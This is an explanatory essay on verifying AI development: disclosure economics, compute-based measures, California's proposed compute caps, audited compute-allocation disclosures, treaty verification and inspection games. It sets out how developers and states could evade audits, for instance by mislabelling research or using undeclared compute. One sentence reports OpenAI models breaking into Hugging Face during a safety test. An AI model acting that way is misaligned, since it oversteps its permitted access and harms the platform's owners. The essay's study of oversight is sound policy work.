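# Verifying and Monitoring AI Development When Developers and States Know More Than Their Inspectors

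## Who knows what about AI development, and who gains from secrecy

Verifying AI development means checking, from outside, what companies and governments claim about the advanced AI systems they build, including how many chips they own, what jobs those chips run, what the resulting models can do, and whether the promised safety work took place. It is needed because of an information asymmetry, in which one party knows something that matters to another party who cannot observe it directly. A company that trains a large model knows what data went in and what went wrong in testing, while its customers, its own government and foreign governments mostly know only what it chooses to tell them. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a range from a parent making sure that a child has brushed its teeth to a state making sure that a nuclear-armed opponent keeps to a treaty, and puts AI near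 the treaty end.

The inspected party (called the prover in technical papers) is the company or state whose claims are being checked, and the verifier is the person, body or state that checks them. Monitoring is the continuing collection of information about an activity. Verification is the use of that information to judge whether a particular claim is true or a promise has been kept. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-technology case in which inspectors visit a data centre, count its chips and install security cameras. Collecting the footage is monitoring, and using it to judge that no chip has left the building is verification. Opacity means that outsiders cannot observe or check an activity's conduct and results, whether or not anyone planned it that way.

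Compute means the chips and machine time used to build and run AI systems, and a workload is a job that runs on the chips. Training workloads build or improve a model, and inference workloads run a finished one, for instance to answer users' requests. Many verification proposals start from compute because chips are physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's briefing paper *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the advantages: frontier models need enormous numbers of chips, large clusters are easier to detect than data or algorithms, chips can't be copied the way files can, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. But a verifier who counts chips learns little about what they are doing, and nothing about whether the resulting model is safe.

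### Three relationships

The public is the worst informed of the outsiders. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. They averaged about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and who uses their models after release and with what effect. Part of the fall may be because the team rewrote its indicators and added new companies that year, but some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published the compute behind its model in 2024 (6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations) but no longer did so in 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls the most influential developers "extremely opaque on critical topics".

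Developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024 agreed to give trusted actors, including their home governments, details that they do not publish. Yet according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), policymakers had limited access to information about how developers test their models, how they monitor emerging risks, and how well their safeguards work. Outside assessments of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks were scarce, and no standard external audit existed. Even evaluators invited by a company usually get only what Harack describes as black-box access. They can put questions to the model and read its answers, but they cannot inspect its training data, algorithms or weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model).

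When one rival state inspects another, the verifier has no legal power over the inspected party. Scher and Thiergart, who ask how the United States and China might check each other's compliance with an agreement, identify three things one state would want to know about the other: where its AI chips are, whether the known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether the model shown in a test is the one actually in use. Military and intelligence projects are the hardest to verify. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) rates them the least likely of all systems to have a public record and the most likely to do irreversible harm. A government that inspects its own companies may also face inspection by a rival, and it may well help a company hide from a foreign inspector what it would demand to see for itself.

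| Relationship | Hidden facts | Hidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Company and public | Training data, training compute, unpublished test results | Whether staff follow the company's published safety rules |
| Company and government | Abilities of unreleased models, weaknesses that internal tests found | Tests that staff skipped or cut short, safeguards that someone switched off |
| State and rival state | Number and location of chips, abilities of military models | Workloads on known chips, movement of chips to undeclared sites |

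The two right-hand columns call for different remedies. A hidden fact is already settled when the verifier asks about it, so the inspected party could in principle prove it just once. A hidden action is a choice that somebody makes because nobody is watching, and they can make it after the proof has been given. For example, evidence that a data centre ran only inference during the day does not show what it will run that night.

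Good results don't reliably show that a developer was careful, so they are a poor substitute for monitoring its work. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) gives an example in which an agent works for a principal who sees only the profit. Luck adds either 0 or 1 to the profit, with equal chances, and effort adds anything from 0 to 0.9. A profit of 1.0 then requires good luck and no effort, while a profit of 0.1 requires bad luck and a little effort, so the agent with the lower profit worked harder. Better results are reliable evidence of more effort only if, the better the result, the more likely it is under high effort relative to low effort. Statisticians call this condition the monotone likelihood ratio property. Similarly, an AI company that has gone a year without a serious accident may have been careful, or it may have been careless but lucky.

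Intentions don't fit well in either column. A state's plan to break an agreement next year is a fact about the present, but no document can prove that the state has no such plan, and it could adopt one the day after the inspection. A verifier can only look for the traces a plan leaves in chips, workloads and spending.

Some facts are unknown even to the party being inspected. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify, because techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are not yet good enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that disclosure can in principle remove proprietary secrecy but does not narrow the growing gap between what systems can do and what their overseers can understand. A regulator with every file on a model might still not know how the model will behave.

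### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Much of this secrecy has legitimate reasons. Companies fear that competitors will copy the insights their lead depends on, and states fear that other states will find and exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. Harack sees both fears along most of the AI supply chain. Records of inference contain what users typed, which may be medical, legal or simply private. Weights need protection because anyone who copies them has the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location of chips or the size of a computing facility may reveal something of strategic value, which is one reason states worry that inspections could be used for espionage. Sometimes publication would also endanger third parties. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely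 used software. The company withheld the details of unpatched flaws and reported them through coordinated disclosure.

Companies and states also have disreputable reasons for secrecy. A company may want to hide a breach of a rule, bury a bad test result, or keep the credit for safety work it never did. A state may want to get ahead while its rival observes a limit that both accepted.

Outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of refusal apart, and one company can have both kinds of motive at once. The respectable reasons may require less secrecy than companies keep. IBM scored 95 in the transparency index in the same year that xAI and Midjourney scored 14, so near-complete disclosure is possible for a commercial developer. IBM's example may not carry over to the companies racing hardest at the frontier, because it sells mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies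 disclose considerably more than the rest. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low score and have little reason to seek a high one.

### Why violators gain from opacity

If honest developers have good reasons to refuse inspection, dishonest developers can refuse too without giving themselves away. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how a market can collapse when buyers cannot tell good from bad, using the example of second-hand cars ("lemons" are the bad ones). Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car should be sold, because buyers value it more than its owner does. But buyers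 cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price, p. Only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at three quarters of p, which is less than the price. This is true whatever p is, so no cars are sold.

The analogy to AI is loose but useful. The buyer corresponds to a customer, regulator or treaty partner, and the price corresponds to trust, permission to operate, or reciprocal restraint. A developer that spends heavily on safety but cannot prove it is treated the same as one that spends nothing. Two states negotiating a limit on training will each discount the other's promise because the other might cheat. A state that intends to comply may then expect to give up more than it gains and stay out, while a state that intends to cheat has every reason to sign. Akerlof divides the harm from dishonesty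 into the cheated buyer's loss and the loss of honest business that never takes place. For AI agreements, the second could be larger. Developers are in one respect in a worse position than car owners, because they choose their quality and can lower it once they have a reputation.

Akerlof saw institutions that vouch for quality as remedies, but cautioned that a certificate is only as credible as its issuer.

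### Disclosure when proof is free

A decade later, two economists reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box can hold from 0 to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Milgrom reached the same result for any interested party who chooses what to show a decision-maker, and gives the example of a regulated firm facing its regulator. The decision-maker's best policy is extreme scepticism, and the firm's best response is to disclose everything.

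Economists call this step-by-step argument unravelling. Suppose developers' safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If all of them stay silent, outsiders assume each has the average quality, 50. Developers above 50 then gain by proving their quality, so they do. The average among those still silent falls to 25, so developers above 25 disclose too, and the average falls to 12.5. This continues until only the very worst developer has nothing to gain by disclosing. If this described the real world, nobody would need inspectors. A standing offer to examine proof would be enough, because outsiders would assume the worst of any company that declined it.

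### Disclosure when proof is costly

Proving a claim about AI development usually takes staff time and outside experts, and it may expose trade secrets or make theft easier. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out the standard model of this case, which goes back to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983).

Keep the even spread from 0 to 100, let outsiders reward each developer with credit equal to the quality they expect of it, and let proof cost c in the same units. A developer of quality x that proves it ends up with x − c. A silent developer receives the average quality of the silent. There is then a cut-off, T, at which the two come out equal, and everyone below it keeps quiet. The average of an even spread from 0 to T is T/2, so

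T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

At c = 20, developers with quality below 40 stay silent, and outsiders value each of them at 20. This is 15 too high for a developer of quality 5 and 15 too low for one of quality 35. The better developer still stays silent, because it would keep only 15 after paying for proof, and its silence raises the value outsiders assign to the worst developers. At c = 50, the cut-off reaches 100 and nobody discloses, because even a flawless developer would keep only 50 after paying for proof, the same as it receives by staying silent.

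| Cost of proof | Who stays silent | Credit for silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the very worst, if anyone | 0 |
| 10 | Quality below 20 | 10 |
| 20 | Quality below 40 | 20 |
| 40 | Quality below 80 | 40 |
| 50 or more | Everyone | 50 |

As long as proof costs no more than 50, the credit a developer gets for staying silent equals the cost of proof, c. The worst developer, with quality 0, therefore gains the full c by staying silent, and any reduction in c reduces its gain by the same amount.

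It is not only the worst who like silence. Smith observes that in this model a firm would prefer, before it learns its own quality, to commit itself never to disclose. The numbers bear this out. At c = 20, six developers in ten pay 20 each for proof, which pulls the average payoff down from 50 to 38. A developer that proves its quality does better than it would under universal silence only if x − 20 exceeds 50, that is, if its quality is above 70. Seven developers in ten would therefore be happier in an industry where nobody disclosed anything. (The sum leaves out whatever the public could do with the information.)

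So a verifier has good reason to let developers prove their claims without revealing much sensitive information. *Who Can Say No?* suggests that laboratories begin by publishing how they make decisions and who can stop a project, since this would help competitors less than information about capabilities. Harack puts more hope in computing techniques that let an outsider check a result without seeing the private data behind it.

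### What the model leaves out

A standing criticism of the model is that it assumes the same cost c for every firm, whereas in AI the best-placed developer may face the highest cost. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. The warning helps defenders, but it also hints to a rival that the laboratory has made progress, and the rival may speed up. The laboratory warns if its reporting cost is below b − Kx, where b is its benefit from warning, x is the added chance that the rival accelerates, and K is the laboratory's loss if the rival does. K is larger for a laboratory with a valuable lead, so whenever warnings lead rivals to accelerate, advanced laboratories warn less often than less advanced ones. Silence can then reflect a valuable lead rather than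 poor safety. Paying laboratories to report is only a partial remedy, because over a wide range a larger reward brings more warnings but also makes a rival more likely to accelerate after each one. Ding's opening example is the Mythos announcement, which OpenAI's chief executive described as "fear-based marketing", though Ding concedes that the public record cannot show whether it changed OpenAI's plans. The result is theoretical and depends on the rival believing that it can still catch up.

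Outsiders may also be unsure whether a silent developer has anything to disclose. Smith presents a model by Dye (1985) in which firms can prove what they know at no cost, but some know nothing and cannot prove that. Suppose, on the same scale, that one developer in five has not run the relevant safety test. Developers who ran it and scored below about 31 can then stay silent, because outsiders cannot tell them from the untested and assume a score of about 31 for every silent developer. If half are untested, the figure rises to about 41. Developers do not fully understand their own models, so ignorance is a plausible excuse, which gives a company a motive not to run the test.

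A developer does not always know which news its audience will welcome. A test showing that a model is unusually capable might please investors but alarm a regulator. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes this uncertainty about the audience's preferences as a further reason to stay silent. In the theoretical paper *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), however, uncertainty about disclosure costs leads firms to reveal bad news systematically. Voluntarily disclosing a flaw therefore does not prove that a developer is unusually virtuous or that it is hiding a worse flaw.

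All these models assume that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested that assumption on 422 people in a laboratory. In each of 45 rounds, a computer showed one player, the sender, a number from 1 to 5, which the sender could report truthfully or withhold. A second player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high and receivers when it was accurate, so in theory only senders with a 1 should stay silent, which would be at most a fifth of cases. Senders stayed silent in 35 per cent of cases. They reported about 95 per cent of the 4s and 5s, 43 per cent of the 2s and only 9 per cent of the 1s. This earned them more, because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. In the journal version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) add that senders' beliefs about how receivers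 would act were accurate on average. Play moved slowly towards the theory when receivers learned the true number after every round. Aggregate information about how often senders had disclosed each number did not have the same effect. Regulators get no such case-by-case correction about the test results that companies withhold.

The models do not include false disclosure. Grossman assumes that sellers do not lie, because a buyer can check the goods for free and hold the seller to a guarantee. A company's account of its own safety tests carries no such guarantee, and selective reporting can make it misleading even if every statement in it is true. The UN Scientific Advisory Board therefore holds that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks.

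The apple buyer can also see the box, an advantage that a verifier of AI development often lacks. Milgrom's result holds only if the decision-maker can tell that something is missing. Outsiders can read silence as bad news about a data centre they know of or a test they know took place, but they can infer nothing from silence about undeclared compute, the chips and workloads that the inspected party has never reported. Those chips may have been smuggled or bought in the ordinary way.

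## Turning a promise into a claim that can be checked

A verifier needs a specific claim to check against the evidence, and most promises about AI are too vague to provide one. The popular promise in 2026 was to "pace" the frontier, which means choosing how fast the most advanced AI develops and slowing down when institutions cannot keep up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing would involve, so opponents attack plans that nobody supports and supporters claim benefits that would never arrive. "Develop safely" is even vaguer, and a company could break either promise and argue for years that it had kept it.

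To make such a promise checkable, the parties must agree on a measurable quantity, a scope (which companies, chips and activities count), a period, and a standard of proof. SB 27, a bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced in the California legislature in December 2026, specifies the first three. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, describe it in *Analyzing SB 27* as capping the percentage of compute that a developer may use for frontier AI research and development. The cap would apply from 1 April 2027 to developers that spent more than $1 billion on such work in the past twelve months and have trained at least one model using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

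The standard of proof sets how sure the verifier must be and how much error it will tolerate. Suppose the cap is 15 per cent and the auditor's measurement can be wrong by 5 points either way. A company at 12 per cent, which is within the cap, could then produce a reading of 17, and a company at 18, which is over it, could produce a reading of 13. Unless the parties agree beforehand which readings count as a breach, they will argue about it afterwards, when each knows which interpretation favours it.

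Some promises apply only under a condition. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) contrasts a cap that always holds with one that begins only when, for example, a model crosses a capability threshold. The think tank IFP favours the conditional kind. It would have policymakers specify which automated research activities carry severe risks, set thresholds for them, and encourage companies that exceed a threshold to move resources elsewhere. A conditional cap avoids slowing anything down before there is a reason to, but the verifier must also check whether the threshold has been reached, since a company that wants to carry on has a motive to report that it has not.

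### Four candidate measures

| Measure | What a verifier can observe | What it stands in for | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Chips in known buildings | The most that their owner could train or run | Newer chips do more work, and better algorithms need fewer of them |
| Size of a training run | The developer's records of the run | The ability of the finished model | Developers find cheaper methods, or add ability after the main run |
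| Share of compute spent on research | Logs of workloads, set against total compute | The speed of progress | The total grows, and companies relabel work |
| Passing a safety test | The model's behaviour during the test | Safe behaviour in use | Models outgrow the test |

The number of chips is the easiest of these to observe. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and location of compute among the things a verifier could check now or in the near future. But a chip count shows only the most that the owner could do, and that maximum rises over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show that the cost of training a model to a given performance falls as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve. More actors can then reach that performance, and each actor can also get more performance than before. A limit set as a fixed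 number of chips or operations therefore weakens every year, even if everyone complies with it. If efficiency doubled each year (an illustrative figure), a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, and a threshold set at 10²⁵ would no longer cover it.

The size of a training run is closer to what people worry about, because it describes a particular model. Scher and Thiergart admit that they use it as a stand-in. They suggest that an ideal agreement might allow development only after an international body had approved a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. But they think AI safety is too poorly understood for that, so they settle for thresholds on pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training.

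A threshold based on training compute was a reasonable choice when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written jointly with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, puts pre-training at 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute at the time, and more pre-training compute consistently produced a more capable model. Developers now also rely heavily on other methods, such as distillation (training one model on another's output), synthetic data, and further training in step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after training with roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the Act's threshold of 10²⁵.

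A model can also become more capable after training if it uses more compute on each answer. A verifier who measured only the training run would miss this gain. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that rapid growth in this kind of inference could undermine rules based on training compute. The report finds the effects harder to predict when a laboratory uses inference internally as part of a more complex training programme.

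Even the compute total is open to dispute. For example, it may be unclear whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards the model trained on it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that such ambiguities could create loopholes in laws that attach duties to a threshold. They propose seven principles for an accounting standard meant to reduce gaming without discouraging responsible work. A developer just under a threshold would have a reason to do less safety work if the compute for it counted towards the total.

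The training compute figure has faults, but it is easy to produce. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that companies already know how much compute they used to train each model and could publish it straight away. She offers this as a starting point for transparency. That seems about right, because the figure would help outsiders follow the trend even if it were a poor way to decide when a rule should apply.

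A cap on the share of compute that goes to research is meant to slow progress in any model. The case for it depends on a link between compute and progress, which *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models using the length of the tasks that AI can complete, its "time horizon". The model assumes that progress in algorithms depends on the compute available for experiments. If the growth rate of compute halves in the model, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. The assumption, which the paper acknowledges is contestable, rules out a runaway in which AI improves its own software without needing more chips.

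Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year, which favours a cap. Yet Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Lifland argues that a rule that only delays large training runs lets better software accumulate unused, so progress may come in a burst when the next run is approved. Capping research compute would at least slow that accumulation.

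Capping the share of compute used for research also doesn't limit the total. If a company's fleet of chips doubles, 15 per cent of it provides as much compute as 30 per cent did before, so the company could keep to its cap every month and still do more research each year. The parties can lower the percentage over time or cap the absolute amount, but either way they need a trustworthy figure for the whole fleet.

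Outsiders can roughly estimate the share without anyone's permission. Epoch AI used press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and earned a gross margin of 40 per cent on $4.5 billion of revenue. Those figures imply about $2.7 billion for inference, and so a split of about 60 to 40 between training and inference. The estimate relies on the company's "optimistic" projections from near the end of the year, and spending is only a loose guide to machine time. Anthropic has since offered to supply better information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* names compute allocation as one of three measures of the company's pace, gives a snapshot of current figures, and announces plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations.

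One alternative to the research cap, an option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, requires companies to use a minimum share of their compute, or even all of it, on inference for outside customers. SB 27 combines a cap with a deployment lag. For a set time after a model's weights last changed, the developer may train, test and sell the model but may not use it to automate its own frontier research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as similar or slightly better than lags, but would ideally combine the two because a cap slows progress immediately and a lag has longer-lasting benefits. The post comes from the same circle that proposed the cap. A lag would not save the verifier much work, because Lifland notes that checking one means showing that no internal workload runs a restricted model, and that requires an account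 of all the compute.

Passing a safety test sounds closest to the promise to "develop safely", but it is also the measure that becomes outdated fastest. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators are falling behind while models' abilities become harder to measure. Harm can also occur during a safety test, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A pass is evidence about one model under one set of conditions, and when the developer reports the result, inspectors also have to decide how far to trust it.

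### Which agreements resemble past treaties

Between rival states the choice of measure matters less than whether anyone can check it without exposing secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examined a range of possible agreements from this angle. They made the problem deliberately hard with four pessimistic assumptions:

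- Developers can train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites need checking too.
- Algorithms may improve rapidly, so a given amount of compute may soon yield far more ability.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes.
- Future treaties may have to govern even those uses in detail.

The first two weaken any measure that relies on large sites or fixed thresholds, and the other two limit what an inspector may see. A scheme that works under all four should also work if conditions turn out to be easier.

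The study sorts agreements into five families and rates how well states could verify each, now and after five years of serious effort.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today | After five years' effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
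| Pool resources | Joint work towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting computational emergencies and responding to them | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Agreements to transfer knowledge or resources are about as easy to check as earlier agreements in fields such as civilian nuclear energy. As with those agreements, the sending state has to decide whether to accept the risk that the receiver will misuse what it gets, and better measurement removes only part of that risk. Pooling resources is easier to check, because a joint institution normally gives its members enough information to see where the resources went. Harack and colleagues cite the European Coal and Steel Community as a case where states pooled industries central to their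 security and prosperity.

Rules about what data centres may compute have no close precedent. Most proposals to slow AI development are rules of this kind, including caps on training runs and on research compute. An inspector can count missiles, but even someone in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025). In the study, specialists forecast that states could verify such rules within a few years if they build purpose-made hardware for data centres and a jointly verified facility for confidential checks. This depends on investment that governments have yet to make. Still, the prospects are better than the table's "No" for today may suggest, because better verification has changed what states could agree on before. New ways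 of checking missiles towards the end of the Cold War helped to make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims" for the two leading AI powers. It sorts the ways of verifying such claims into three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Existing proposals include examples of each. Human-led audits, which the UN board lists and which need some access and trust, are a form of oversight. Cryptographic records that are hard to falsify let the inspected party prove a claim while revealing less of the information behind it. The Oxford study's special hardware builds the check into the data centre. A single claim may need more than one approach. For example, a meter on a chip can run around the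 clock, but it takes an auditor to judge whether a project deserves the label "safety research". Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding ones both countries accept will take more research, testing and talks with the authorities and industry.

### A worked case: disclosing how a company uses its compute

A company that invites an auditor in has an easier task than a state facing a rival. The most detailed recent attempt to write a checkable claim concerns companies. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes Verified Compute Allocation Disclosure, in which each AI company regularly publishes how it divides its compute and an independent auditor verifies the figures.

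The company begins by logging every workload in a database. Each entry records the machine time in GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour), the type of chip, the time window and who ran the job. Entries for research jobs also include the code, the datasets and pointers to any AI agents the job started. Entries for inference record which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the output feeds into training. The company also keeps transcripts, unless a customer's terms forbid it to retain data.

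Next the company converts its different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, and sorts the workloads using both AI classifiers and human reviewers. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, as anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. This includes experimenting on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training stronger models, and using AI internally to support any of these. The company then estimates idle compute, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

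The result is an allocation like the one in the middle column below. The right-hand column shows their example of the same company after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
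| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In an invented example, a company's capabilities total, including the traffic that feeds back into training, is 66 per cent before and 20 per cent after.

The company would then publish the allocation, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, the conversion rates between chips, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Such a sample is good at exposing widespread mislabelling, provided that someone can recognise a mislabelled project from its description. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabelled, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only a fiftieth were, it would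 include one about 45% of the time.

Dean and Larsen want the disclosure to go through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires of large developers, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with real penalties. They expect chief executives and boards who face liability to check the numbers to protect themselves. A third-party auditor would then verify the disclosure. Who should choose and pay that auditor is a question for the design of the monitoring body.

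The weakest point in this chain is the line between capabilities research and everything else. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. The company classifies the projects first, knows far more about each one than the auditor does, and gains from every doubtful case it places outside the cap. It can do this without lying, because researchers can sincerely describe their work by its safety benefits and managers can favour projects that qualify. In the "after" column, if half of the 11 per cent under other research were really capabilities work, the true capabilities total would be 25.5 per cent instead of 20.

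In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set requirements for a usable definition. Restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow progress, even when companies reframe their work to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet these requirements, but they reject this definition because it would leave no room for safety research and would restrict outside access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. They accept a fuzzy boundary and lean towards over-counting, since wrongly restricting a harmless project does less harm than exempting one that speeds up AI. They also ignore activities that use little compute. If their definition proves too hard to apply, they would drop the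 exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development, which would make the rule easier to check but worse for safety research.

The basic scheme may be good enough as a transparency measure, because a company that only has to publish its allocation loses little by reporting it honestly. Dean and Larsen think the same method is too weak to verify a slowdown. A binding cap would put it under "significant adversarial pressure", since any compute left out of the count lets the company do that much more research. Lifland divides the auditor's task into confirming that the visible compute follows the claimed allocation and confirming that no other compute exists. The basic scheme can fail at either. Dean and Larsen worry most about the use of compute outside the company's own fleet and the misclassification of capabilities work, and they note that both can happen without explicit deception.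 Executives could also lie, or staff could conspire without the leadership's knowledge.

Larsen and Dean (2026) argue that a more robust audit, with additional measures on top of the basic scheme, could hold the error to about 6 per cent even when the company has strong reasons to cheat. This estimate is theoretical. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they say that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

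Whether 6 per cent is good enough depends on the claim being checked. Larsen and Dean discuss capping capabilities research at 15 per cent from January 2027, which they roughly estimate would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of AI systems improving AI, by a year. If the 6 per cent is a share of the company's total compute, a company that reported 15 per cent might really be at 21 per cent, two-fifths over the cap. An auditor could still easily distinguish it from a company that had carried on at 66 per cent. But to be sure that the true figure was no higher than 15 per cent, the auditor would have to require a reported figure of 9 per cent or less.

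## Setting how likely detection has to be

No monitoring arrangement catches every breach, and each improvement costs money or gives inspectors more access to secrets, so the designer has to decide how likely detection must be. That depends on how much the inspected party would gain by cheating, which it knows better than anyone else, and on whether inspectors would discover the cheating early enough to prevent that gain.

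### The inspection game

Game theorists treat this as an inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to comply with a rule and the other chooses how thoroughly to inspect. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces such games to the arms control problems of the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives an example in which a violator gains 2 if nobody inspects and loses 1 if an inspector comes. Suppose complying brings 0 and the chance of an inspection is q. Violating then brings an average of 2(1 − q) − q, or 2 − 3q. Once q reaches two thirds, violating brings no more than complying, so a violator who cares only about the average has no reason to violate. The inspector can therefore deter every violation by inspecting only two thirds of the time.

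Inspectors miss some violations. If an inspector comes with probability q and then finds a violation with probability λ, the average gain from violating is 2 − 3λq. An inspector who finds four violations in five has to come 83 per cent of the time to deter this violator. One who finds only half of them cannot deter it even by inspecting constantly, because violating still brings 0.5 on average. If the violator lost 5 instead of 1 when caught, the same inspector could deter it by coming 57 per cent of the time.

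Heavier penalties work less well when the inspector can adjust how often it inspects. In the standard solution, each side acts at random, in proportions that leave the other side indifferent between its options. As *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains, each side's behaviour then depends only on the other side's payoffs. Suppose catching a violator is worth five times what an inspection costs the inspector. Violations settle at one in five, because if they were any rarer, inspections would not be worthwhile, inspectors would stop coming and violators would return. Doubling the penalty halves the number of inspections and leaves the number of violations unchanged. This solution assumes perfectly rational players who randomise on purpose, but real inspectors and violators may adapt more gradually.

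An inspector can escape the paradox by committing in advance to a rate of inspection, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. The other side then knows that inspections will continue even when the inspector expects to find nothing. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) applies this to an inspector with a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period and an opponent who can count them. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the opponent complies until the last visit, after which inspections no longer deter it. An AI monitoring body with a fixed annual quota would have the same problem whenever it used up its inspections before the end of the year. If its members cut its budget after a few years in which inspectors found nothing, it could no longer keep its commitment.

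### The covert adversary

Cryptographers reached a similar idea while looking for more efficient ways to let people who distrust each other compute something together. They had traditionally designed for two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest opponent follows the procedure but tries to learn more than it should, while a malicious one may do anything. Protection against semi-honest opponents is efficient but weak, and protection against malicious ones was too inefficient for most practical uses. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2007) proposed a third kind, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but only if unlikely to be caught. They thought this described many companies, politicians and diplomats, who would find getting caught too embarrassing.

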